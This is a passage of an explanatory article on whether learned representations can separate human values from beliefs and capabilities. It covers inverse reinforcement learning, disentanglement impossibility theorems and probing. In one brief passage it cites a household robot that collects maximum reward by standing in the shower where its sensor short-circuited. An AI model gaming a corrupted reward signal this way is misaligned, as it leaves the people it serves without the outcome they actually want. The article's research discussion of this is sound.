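# Can values be separated from beliefs and capabilities inside learned representations?

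## What would it mean to separate values from beliefs and capabilities?

Many machine-learning models learn from records of what people do, such as purchases, clicks, written text and choices between two chatbot answers. What a person does depends on what they want, what they think is true and how well they act on both. A model that predicts behaviour well must reflect all three in some form, and researchers in several fields have asked whether it is possible to separate what people want from what they believe and how capable they are. Economists study this problem when they infer preferences from choices. Machine-learning researchers study it in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal behind a person's behaviour, and in work on recovering the hidden causes of data.

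An agent's values are the things it wants for their own sake. Formal models represent them as a reward or utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Its beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to states of the world and to the effects of its actions. Its capabilities are how well it turns values and beliefs into action, including how far ahead it plans, how often it makes mistakes and what biases it has.

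### One choice, four explanations

Suppose a person decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. They believe the chance of rain is q, v is the value to them of staying dry if it rains, and c is the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella, measured on the same scale as v. Taking the umbrella is then worth qv − c more to them than leaving it. People don't always choose the better option, so the usual model makes that option more likely but not certain. In this model, the log-odds of taking the umbrella (the natural logarithm of the chance of taking it divided by the chance of leaving it) equal β(qv − c). The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If β is large, they almost always choose it; if β is zero, they are equally likely to choose either option; and if β is negative, they favour the worse one.

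This is the two-option case of the softmax, or logit, rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, shows that the two fields arrived at the rule independently.

Suppose the person takes the umbrella on 73% of mornings, a log-odds of 1. At least four quite different kinds of people would take it that often.

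| Reading | β | q | v | c | β(qv − c) | Umbrella worth taking if the real chance of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | above 25% |
| Doubts the rain | 1 | 0.25 | 8 | 1 | 1 | above 12.5% |
| Erratic chooser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | above about 17% |
| Mirror image | −1 | 0.5 | −4 | −1 | 1 | below 25% |

The person who doubts the rain thinks it half as likely as the baseline person does and minds getting wet twice as much. The erratic chooser also minds getting wet more than the baseline person, but follows their own interests less reliably. The mirror image likes carrying an umbrella, likes getting wet, and tends to pick whichever option they like less. A longer record of similar mornings would not help distinguish the four. A change of circumstances, such as a forecast the person trusts, could rule some of them out, but it would never distinguish the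 baseline person from the mirror image, because flipping the signs of β, v and c together leaves the log-odds unchanged for any q.

Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. For example, doubling v and c while halving β changes only the unit of measurement. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats this as unproblematic, because rescaling a reward function preserves the order of preferences. But the readings in the table differ in more than their units. The ratio of v to c is 4 for the baseline, 8 for the person who doubts the rain and 6 for the erratic chooser. The mirror image has the same ratio as the baseline, but every preference is reversed.

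In 1957, Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm argued against logical behaviourism, the attempt to define mental states as dispositions to behave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* entry explains their argument with the example of an umbrella. Wanting to stay dry disposes someone to carry an umbrella only if they also believe it might rain, and that belief disposes them to carry one only if they want to stay dry.

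Chisholm's *Perceiving* (1957) gives a harder case, in which Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. We might try to define this expectation as a bodily state that meeting her would satisfy and missing her would disrupt. But Jones may meet her and take her for someone else. He may be at the railway station but believe it is the bus terminal, so that her appearance surprises him. Or he may not care, and never look for her. Each repair to the definition brings back a word like "believes", "takes" or "looks for", which the definition was supposed to remove. The argument shows that nobody can infer values or beliefs from behaviour without assuming something about the other, though it does not show that the two are the same thing.

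### Policies, planners and rewards

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each situation; here it is "take the umbrella with probability 0.73". A planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. They call the pair a decomposition of the policy π when p(R) = π. The task is to infer R from behaviour, which reveals π at best.

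The scheme has only two parts, so a false belief about the weather counts as a defect in the planner. Treating beliefs as a separate part leaves three unknowns instead of two, which does not make the problem easier.

The mirror image can be expressed exactly in this notation. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a negative planner −p, which does with a reward function R whatever p would do with −R. Giving −p the reward −R therefore produces the same policy as giving p the reward R. They also prove a far more general result, that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner reconciles the two. In ordinary life, people rule out the mirror image by making a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply this assumption. For example, nearly everyone assumes without noticing that people tend towards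 what they like, or β > 0.

Even where β belongs in the scheme depends on an assumption of this sort. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person picks the best option every time. Choices look random only because the observer cannot see some of the reasons, such as a heavy bag that morning, and a low β means that these unseen reasons matter a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same formula to describe a planner that makes random mistakes. The 27% of mornings without an umbrella therefore reflect the person's preferences in the economic models, but are mistakes in Armstrong and Mindermann's account.

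### Recovering a factor and recovering a block

A trained model turns its input into a long list of internal numbers, called activations, which are its representation of the input. Nothing inside the model is labelled β, q, v or c. These quantities in the umbrella formula are latent factors, hidden variables that help generate the data and that nobody observes directly. The unknown map from latent factors to observed data is called the mixing function.

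A factor is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, apart from harmless relabelling or rescaling. For behaviour, Rawat and Rust ask whether one can invert the map from preferences and beliefs to the policy. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) ask the same kind of question about representations, namely when one can invert the mixing function to recover the true factors.

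The umbrella example shows that good prediction does not establish whether a network separates values from beliefs. To predict this person's choice, the network needs only one number, the log-odds of 1. It could compute v and q separately to get that number, or it could store their product qv, which combines a value and a belief and equals 2 both for the baseline person and for the one who doubts the rain. A representation is disentangled if each part of it varies with only one latent factor, and entangled otherwise, so a representation with a component that stores qv is entangled.

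*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two standards of success. The stricter one requires recovering every factor individually. If the true factors are z₁, …, zₙ, then each learned coordinate j must equal hⱼ(zₖ), where hⱼ is an invertible function of one variable and each coordinate corresponds to a different factor zₖ. The factors can appear in any order and on any scale, but no coordinate can mix two of them.

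The weaker standard, which Li and colleagues say is often more realistic, sorts the factors into blocks and requires only that each learned block be an invertible function of one true block. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) gives the usual definition, under which a block is identified when the learned version contains "all and only information about" it. Factors within a block may stay mixed together. If every factor is its own block, the weaker standard is the same as the stronger one.

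The weaker standard would be enough for values. An assistant doesn't need to find v in one coordinate and c in another, because if the network stored v + c and v − c, anyone could solve for both. The block would fail the standard if it contained a trace of q or β, or if it left out part of the person's values. Results of this kind exist for other data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues studied training on pairs of images, an original and an altered copy, in which some factors ("content") always stay the same and others ("style") may change. They proved that, under stated conditions, such training recovers the content block up to an invertible map. Their proof also allows the factors to depend on each other, which earlier work mostly ruled out. That is encouraging here, since what people want and what they believe are unlikely to vary independently.

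The two literatures count different changes as harmless. Work on utility functions allows only adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, while work on latent factors allows any invertible function, including one that replaces v with −v. A theorem could therefore guarantee that a block contains exactly the person's values without showing whether a high number means that they love or hate getting wet. Determining the direction and scale requires outside information.

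### Influence, readability and isolation

People who say that a model "represents human values" may mean that values affect its predictions, that a researcher can read values from its activations, or that one component carries values and nothing else. The last claim is much stronger than the other two.

In a made-up town, everyone has β = 1, q = 0.5 and c = 1, and people differ only in v. A network receives a description of each person and the weather forecast, and one of its components holds the log-odds of taking an umbrella. Raising v from 4 to 5 moves the log-odds from 1 to 1.5 and the predicted frequency from 73% to 82%, so values affect the predictions. A probe, which is a small predictor trained to read a chosen property from a model's activations, will recover v perfectly from this component, because v is always twice the log-odds plus two. When the rainy season raises everyone's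 q to 0.75, a person whose v is still 4 has log-odds of 2, and the probe's estimate of v is 6. The estimate is wrong because the log-odds depend on beliefs as well as values, and only the person's belief has changed.

A network can also use information that a probe can't read well, and a probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. To test which activations the network used, they copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed. In the middle layers, copying the activations at a single shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the last layers, probes read the count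 from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations changed nothing. The pattern held across twenty pairs of images. This result from one small network on a toy task doesn't show how often such mismatches occur in large models, but it is enough to show that a probe's success or failure doesn't settle what a network uses.

A more direct test is to delete the information the probe reads and observe how the model behaves. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work using this method, called amnesic probing, which found no necessary link between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the information to the task. It also cites a requirement from later work that the deletion must remove all of the target property and leave unrelated information intact. The second condition is hard to meet for values. In the rainy town, deleting the log-odds component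 would remove q along with v.

Showing that a component matters also doesn't show what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since the same effect of an intervention may fit several accounts of what the component does. If a researcher doubles a component that holds qv, the network predicts more umbrellas. It would do the same if the component held the desire to stay dry, or if it held the expectation of rain. Hu and colleagues also warn researchers who use models to learn about the world that a network may rely on computations unlike those that produced its training data. A cleanly isolated "value" component would still be a hypothesis about the people whose choices trained the network, and would need testing on them.

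### Serving the error

Isolating values matters most when somebody acts on the result. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner cannot resist Doritos and has limited the habit by buying only a few small bags. Because those bags always get eaten, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating extremely well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. Kleinberg et al. argue that more data of the same kind would improve the prediction but would not help identify the owner's preference, because that requires an account of how wants turn into behaviour.

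The real cases in Kleinberg et al. have the same structure. Software that learns to read X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, and studies suggest that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. Kleinberg et al. know of no system for automating medical judgments that accounts for fatigue. They also describe an audit of Facebook, whose main feed ranks friends' posts by predicted engagement. The feed placed posts by friends of another race or religion lower, even after the auditors controlled for interest in the content, although the same users said they wanted to see both groups' posts equally. Kleinberg et al. attribute this to quick, automatic clicking, because Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, showed no such pattern, and time pressure increased the bias in a laboratory version. That evidence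 is good, but their conclusion still assumes that the survey answers reflect the users' true values and that the clicks are lapses. Someone who thinks that people flatter themselves in surveys could conclude the opposite, and choosing between the two readings again requires a normative assumption.

Newer assistants try to infer the person's state of mind explicitly. *MindZero* (2026) aims to estimate a user's beliefs and goals together from their actions so far, and to use the estimate and its uncertainty to decide how to help. Such a system would face the umbrella problem directly if it packed the person's bag. When the real chance of rain is 15%, it should pack the umbrella for the person who doubts the rain and for the mirror image, but not for the other two. At 50%, it should pack the umbrella for everyone except the mirror image.

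Copying the person's choices doesn't solve the problem. At even odds of rain, the baseline person would be better off taking the umbrella every time, but an assistant that copies them leaves it behind on 27% of mornings. If the person forgot it on those mornings, the assistant repeats their mistake. But if they left it behind because their bag was heavy, an assistant that always packs it overrides a good reason. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes behavioural economics as stuck in the same position: deferring to people's choices leaves their mistakes in place, while correcting the mistakes by steering everyone towards one option plays down real differences in what they want.

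## Why can unlabelled data not single out the true hidden factors?

The umbrella record gave only one number per person, the log-odds of taking an umbrella, so it could hardly have revealed several hidden factors. Richer unlabelled data generally can't single them out either, however much of it there is. Suppose a network learns from people's purchases, messages and journeys, and that these reflect values and beliefs in so many ways that anyone who knew the mixing function could work out both exactly. The network is given neither the mixing function nor labels for each person's true values and beliefs, so it has to learn the hidden factors and the mixing function together from the data alone.

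### The theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that unlabelled data cannot single out the true hidden factors in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their model first draws d latent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) from a distribution P, then draws an observation x from a distribution that depends on z. The learner sees many observations but never sees z.

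The theorem assumes that there are at least two factors and that they are independent, with a joint density p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). It places no restriction on how x depends on z. Under these assumptions there are infinitely many invertible functions f, each mapping the set of possible z onto itself, with two properties:

1. The transformed factors f(z) have exactly the same distribution as z. In symbols, P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u.
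2. Every transformed factor depends on every original one. In symbols, ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u.

In a second, hypothetical world, f(z) are the true factors, and the process that produces x first undoes f and then continues as before. Both worlds produce the same observations with the same probabilities. A representation with one coordinate per factor in the first world is completely entangled in the second. A method that uses only x must produce the same representation in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) stresses that infinite data would not help, because the data have the same distribution in both worlds.

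### Rotating values into beliefs

The proof is easiest to follow with two Gaussian factors. Let z₁ be a value, how much a person minds getting wet, and let z₂ be a belief, how likely they think rain is. Suppose that across the population each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and that the two are independent. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

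This depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the point (0, 0). On a chart with one dot per person, the dots form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives two new ones:

w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Squaring w₁ and w₂ and adding the results gives w₁² + w₂² = z₁² + z₂², because the cross terms cancel. A rotation also preserves area, so (w₁, w₂) has the same density as (z₁, z₂). The new factors are therefore also independent standard Gaussians.

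It remains to reproduce the data. If the true mixing function is g, so that x = g(z₁, z₂), define a changed mixing function that undoes the rotation first:

g̃(w₁, w₂) = g((w₁ + w₂)/√2, (w₂ − w₁)/√2).

For every person, g̃(w₁, w₂) equals g(z₁, z₂), so the changed model reproduces each individual record as well as the overall pattern. A neural network can easily implement the changed model because its first layer can absorb the rotation, as Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*.

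| Person | Minds getting wet (z₁) | Expects rain (z₂) | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes rain | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Expects rain | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dislikes rain, after a sunny forecast | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The factor w₂ is high for people who both mind rain and expect it, and w₁ is high for people who mind rain more than they expect it. A network that stores w₁ and w₂ has lost no information, but each number mixes a value with a belief. Suppose a researcher labels w₁ "value" because it rises with z₁. A sunny forecast changes only the first person's belief, but it doubles their measured "value" from 0.71 to 1.41.

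Other angles work too, so the family is infinite. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep the factors separate, because they just swap the factors or flip their signs. People find minding rain a more natural quantity than w₁ because they already have the concepts of value and belief, but nothing in x supplies those concepts.

### Factors that are not Gaussian

A plain rotation would leave a trace if the factors had some other distribution. Two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. At the diamond's left and right corners w₁ is extreme and w₂ can take only one value, so the new factors are no longer independent. The general proof avoids this by converting the factors to Gaussians first:

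1. Replace each factor by its percentile in the population, written as a number between 0 and 1. This makes it uniform.
2. Convert each percentile into the Gaussian score that has the same percentile.
3. Rotate the Gaussian scores.
4. Convert the rotated scores back into percentiles.
5. Convert the percentiles back into the original units, using each factor's own distribution.

Every step is invertible and keeps the factors independent, and together the steps leave the distribution of factors across the population exactly as it was. Only the rotation mixes the factors, since the other steps treat each one separately. For example, suppose someone is at the 90th percentile for minding rain and the 50th for expecting it. Their Gaussian scores are 1.28 and 0, which the rotation turns into 0.91 and 0.91, putting them at the 82nd percentile on both new factors. If only their expectation of rain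 then rises, to the 70th percentile, both new factors change, to the 70th and 90th percentiles.

The conversions change the scales nonlinearly, so they are possible only if the mixing function can be nonlinear. This is why statisticians could solve an older, linear version of the problem. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) begins its review with factor analysis, which explains measurements as weighted sums of hidden Gaussian factors and has long had the rotation problem. Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the weighted sums but assumes that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. A sum of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations of the measurements are the original factors. ICA can use this to separate several mixed signals, but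 it cannot determine their order, sign or scale.

The trick fails if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. Georges Darmois's 1952 construction shows why. Suppose we have people's heights and weights, and we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. Knowing someone's height doesn't help predict this percentile, so the two are independent, and together they determine the original data. But we could also start from weight and compute height percentiles, or start from any mixture of the two. Each choice gives a different pair of independent candidate factors.

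Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended the construction in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999). They proved that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and showed how to build families of them. Khemakhem and colleagues point out the absurd consequence that any variable in the raw data could count as one of the true hidden factors. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the construction produces independent components even when the real sources were not independent. Finding independent factors in behavioural data is therefore no evidence that they correspond to anything in the people who produced the data. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction in which every factor mixes with every other, and acknowledged that readers who knew the earlier work might not be surprised.

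### Twelve thousand models

The result mattered because many researchers were trying to do what it ruled out. In the late 2010s, the leading disentanglement methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. The variants limited how much information the list could carry, or encouraged the numbers to be statistically independent of each other.

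Locatello and colleagues tested six of these methods on seven image datasets with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds, which set the starting point of training. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A model with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

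They also found no way to identify, without labels, the runs that happened to disentangle the factors well. Scores that need no labels, such as how accurately a network rebuilt its images, did not reliably correlate with disentanglement. They then tried choosing settings on a dataset where labels were available. On the same dataset with a new seed, those settings matched or beat randomly chosen ones 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement changed as well.

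*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and found the same 37% and 59%. It also found that measures of disentanglement could conflict. Two models that looked about equally disentangled to the eye scored 0.66 and 0.33 on one measure, but 0.77 and 0.94 on another, which reversed their order.

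The seed's influence is what we would expect if the training objective doesn't distinguish z from f(z), because something else must then determine which one the network learns. This doesn't prove that explanation, since seeds also affect how well training goes in general. The experiments are also old and used small networks with ten latent numbers, mostly on simple synthetic images, so they are weak evidence about how a large modern model organises what it learns. The theorem doesn't depend on the model's size or age.

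### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible dataset, but a method could still succeed on a particular one. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit through its inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make it favour some solutions over others. Locatello and colleagues argue that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data, namely that the model favours a specific set of solutions and that those solutions are the true ones for the data.

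Favouring simpler mixing functions can single out the true factors only if we also assume that the true function is the simpler one. The changed mixing function g̃ looks more complicated than g only because we built it from g by adding a step. Someone who started with g̃ would build g in the same way. In a given case one of them may really be simpler, and a network that favours simple functions may then find it, whether or not it is the true one.

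Other researchers restrict the geometry of the mixing function. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) accepts the impossibility result and studies mixing functions with orthogonal Jacobians. Roughly, small changes in different factors must move the data in perpendicular directions. The 45-degree rotation usually violates this condition, because the rotated factors move the data in perpendicular directions only if the original two factors moved it equally far. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already studied that exceptional case, in which the mixing function preserves angles. They proved that for two factors, with some further assumptions, the solution is unique except for a rotation.

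Human behaviour probably does not satisfy such a condition. In the umbrella formula, a stronger wish to stay dry and a stronger expectation of rain push the same choice in the same direction, so their effects are parallel. In richer data the two might affect different things, but there is no obvious reason for their effects to be perpendicular everywhere. Another approach leaves the mixing function almost unrestricted and adds information about time or context instead.

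### Runs that agree and runs that are right

Separate training runs often learn similar representations, even though unlabelled data do not determine the hidden factors. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) explains why this agreement does not imply that the networks have found the true factors.

They call a representation statistically identifiable if any two runs that reach the best possible training score produce the same representation, up to a small error ε and an allowed transformation h, such as a rotation. If f and f′ are the representations from two such runs, then ‖f − h(f′)‖ ≤ ε for some allowed h. Structural identifiability requires every such run to match the true latent factors u, so that ‖h(f) − u‖ ≤ ε. Runs that are all close to the truth must be close to one another, so structural identifiability implies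 statistical identifiability. The converse is false, because if the architecture biases training towards w₁ and w₂, every run may produce them even when the true factors are z₁ and z₂.

Whether two training runs agree also depends on which transformations count as harmless. For GPT-style language models, earlier theory that Nelson and colleagues build on guarantees agreement only in the layer just before the output, and only up to an invertible linear map. A rotation is such a map, so one run could store a value and a belief separately while another stored two mixtures of them, and the runs would still count as agreeing.

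Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. When they aligned the copies with the best linear map, the average mismatch was 13% of the representation's diameter. When they could only match individual coordinates, it was 22%. A separate "value" coordinate would require this second, weaker kind of match.

Getting from agreement to truth takes further assumptions about the world. Nelson and colleagues prove that applying ICA to a learned representation approximately recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, if four conditions hold:

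- The factors are independent and not Gaussian.
- The mixing function is smooth and invertible, and comes close to preserving distances.
- The network's decoder, the part that rebuilds the data, also comes close to preserving distances.
- The network rebuilds its data perfectly.

They tested the recipe on four image datasets with known factors and scored how well each learned coordinate isolated a single factor. Adding ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best specialised method scored 0.59. On photographs of a robot, the recipe scored 0.44 and a specialised method scored 0.51. This is good evidence that suitable assumptions can make separation work. But the comparison used labels to choose among training settings, so it shows the best case and doesn't solve the problem of choosing settings without labels.

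For human values, we have no list of true factors to score a representation against. Nelson and colleagues say that, in practice, nobody can check a similar assumption made in earlier work without access to the true factors. If ten networks trained on the same people's behaviour all contained the same "value" component, that would show that the data, architecture and training procedure together favour it, but the component could still mix what those people want with what they expect.

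### When values and beliefs are correlated

The theorem assumes independent factors, and real values and beliefs probably aren't independent, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover people. Someone who hates getting wet may check the forecast more often, and someone who longs for a sunny weekend may talk themselves into expecting one. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for dependent factors, and Khemakhem and colleagues show how to derive one from Hyvärinen and Pajunen's work. The method converts the dependent factors into independent Gaussians, rotates them, and then reverses the conversion.

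Suppose value (z₁) and belief (z₂) are both standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.5. The best prediction of a person's belief score is then half their value score. The part of belief that value doesn't predict, scaled to unit variance, is r = (z₂ − 0.5z₁)/√0.75, which is independent of value. We can rotate z₁ and r by 45 degrees, then solve the same formula for a new belief score, which restores the correlation. A person with a value of 1 and a belief of 0.5 now has a "value" of 0.71 and a "belief" of 0.97. Across the population, the new pair has the same distribution as the old one, including the correlation of 0.5, and a suitably changed mixing function again reproduces every record.

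Correlation also causes a problem for methods that look for independent factors. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained 4,260 models and found that such methods failed to disentangle correlated factors. If value and belief are correlated, a representation that stores each in its own coordinate has correlated coordinates too, so a method that requires independence must rule it out. When the factors are independent, the same method at least keeps the correct representation among the candidates. The paper also showed that very few labels were enough to realign the entangled factors after training, but this fix is not available when the data are unlabelled.

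## Why can the same behaviour be explained by any values?

The theorem on unlabelled data concerns a learner who knows nothing about how hidden factors produce the data. Someone observing behaviour has at least some idea of how wants lead to actions. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't work out what a person wants without assuming something about how the person plans. This is true even if the observer knows how the environment responds to every action and what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because this observer can already predict every action.

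### Any reward function fits any policy

In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, a reward R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and everything else about the person belongs to the planner p. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, which makes the pair a candidate explanation of the person's behaviour.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This is true because p can be a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π.

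Suppose a person takes an umbrella when rain is forecast and leaves it at home otherwise. This policy fits someone who wants to stay dry and plans well. It also fits someone who wants to get soaked, or who cares only about growing tomatoes, if their planner produces the same umbrella routine regardless of what they want. The second half of the theorem says that any planner that can produce a given policy does so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any values, and it rules out only the planners that can't produce it.

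The same point holds for an observer who reasons with probabilities. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy π, the observer needs P(π | R), which is the sum of P(π | R, p)P(p) over all planners p. The observer can't compute this sum without first deciding how probable each planner is, and the policy doesn't determine those probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's principle that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is".

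A planner that ignores its reward function is an odd model of a person, so the obvious response is to allow only plausible planners, as practical methods already do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that every such method must assume a behavioural model, meaning a specific relationship between reward and policy, and that data generated from the standard models differ observably from human data. These differences matter because a method that assumes only random mistakes will treat a systematic mistake as a preference. If someone forgets their umbrella every Monday because they are rushing, the method will infer that they mind the rain less on Mondays.

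### The cost of a wrong guess

An assistant has to act despite this ambiguity. Its regret is the total reward that the best possible policy would have earned for the person, minus the total that its own policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied agents whose reward signal can contain arbitrary errors. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

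The proof pairs each reward function R with its reverse, −R. The person's behaviour is compatible with both, so the assistant can't adapt its policy to whichever is true. Let M be the total reward of the best policy under R, m that of the worst and V that of the assistant's. The assistant's regret under R is M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best policy has total reward −m, the assistant's has −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the largest regret possible under R, choosing the R for which it is greatest gives the bound.

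For example, suppose the chance of rain is 50% every morning and the assistant decides whether to pack the umbrella. Having it is worth one unit to the baseline person and minus one unit to the mirror image. Over 100 mornings, always packing it gives the baseline person the best possible result and leaves the mirror image 100 units short of theirs. Never packing it does the opposite. Packing it on 50 mornings leaves each of them 50 units short. No other schedule has a smaller worst case, so if the aim is to limit the worst case, the assistant might as well toss a coin and ignore everything it has observed.

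Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that finds it receives maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited its sensor, in which case standing there is useless. If the robot bakes cakes instead, that reward may be the faulty one. They don't find their result surprising, because allowing every possible error leaves no connection between the reward the robot observes and the true one. The bound also covers only the worst case. It gives no reason to think that the reversed reward function is likely, and an assistant with good reason to think it unlikely can expect to do much better.

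### Simple explanations with the wrong values

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that an observer can't solve this problem by preferring the simplest compatible pair. The usual response to no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method can succeed without assumptions, is to prefer simple explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but scientists prefer a simple one.

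They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They describe three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, that are very simple by this measure but get the values wrong. To build these pairs, they define a reward function R_π that gives 1 to the action the policy picks in each situation and 0 to every other action.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What an assistant would do if it pursued this reward function |
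|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs π whatever the reward function | Zero for everything | Treat all outcomes as equally good |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | Keep the person doing exactly what they do now |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | Stop the person from doing what they do now |

All three reproduce the umbrella routine. When the forecast is for rain, R_π is 1 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it, so the greedy planner takes it. The anti-greedy planner's reward is −1 for taking it and 0 for leaving it, and it picks the action with the lower reward, so it takes the umbrella too.

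The greedy pair makes the person perfectly rational, since everything they do earns the highest reward available. In a talk about the result, Armstrong says the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be like this, with every decision counted as the best one the person could have made. In a similar construction known to economists, the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of its probability. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward always fits the observed choices perfectly, although it generally differs from the true reward.

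The degenerate pairs are short because each is little more than the policy itself:

1. Take any compatible pair, including the true one. A program that outputs the pair can be turned into a program that outputs π by adding one instruction: run the planner on the reward function. So the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the pair.
2. Take the shortest program for π. Adding "ignore the reward function and output this policy" gives the indifferent pair. Adding "give 1 to whatever this policy does, and pick the highest number" gives the greedy pair, and two changes of sign turn that into the anti-greedy pair.
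3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is.

A separate argument covers the mirror pair (−p, −R), the general form of the mirror image in the umbrella example. Changing two signs turns the true pair into its mirror, and changing them again turns it back, so neither pair can have a much longer description than the other. Suppose the shortest program for the umbrella routine chooses the action with the lowest value of some quantity D. The person is sensible if D is a cost, such as discomfort, and perverse if D is a reward, but the program is the same in both cases.

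### What counts as a simple program

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the true pair of planner and reward function, and every other pair needs an enormous program. Simplicity would then pick out the true pair. The lengths of an object's shortest programs in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between the languages. That length is the same for every object, but it can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages chosen.

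To exclude rigged languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting a compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs, or into its mirror, never adds more than c bits to the shortest program. They prove that in such a language each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and each mirror pair is within c bits of its original. They cannot prove how small c has to be for a language to be reasonable in the ordinary sense, so they leave that to intuition and call the overall claim semi-formal.

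The size of c matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. Ten bits is a tiny fraction of the length of a program that reproduces a person's behaviour, but a ten-bit difference makes the shorter explanation about a thousand times as probable. If the true pair were the simplest, even by a few bits, the prior could still favour it over the degenerate pairs.

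Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that the true pair is much longer than the degenerate pairs. By the "true" pair they mean one that fits human judgements about what is rational, and they offer three reasons to think it is long:

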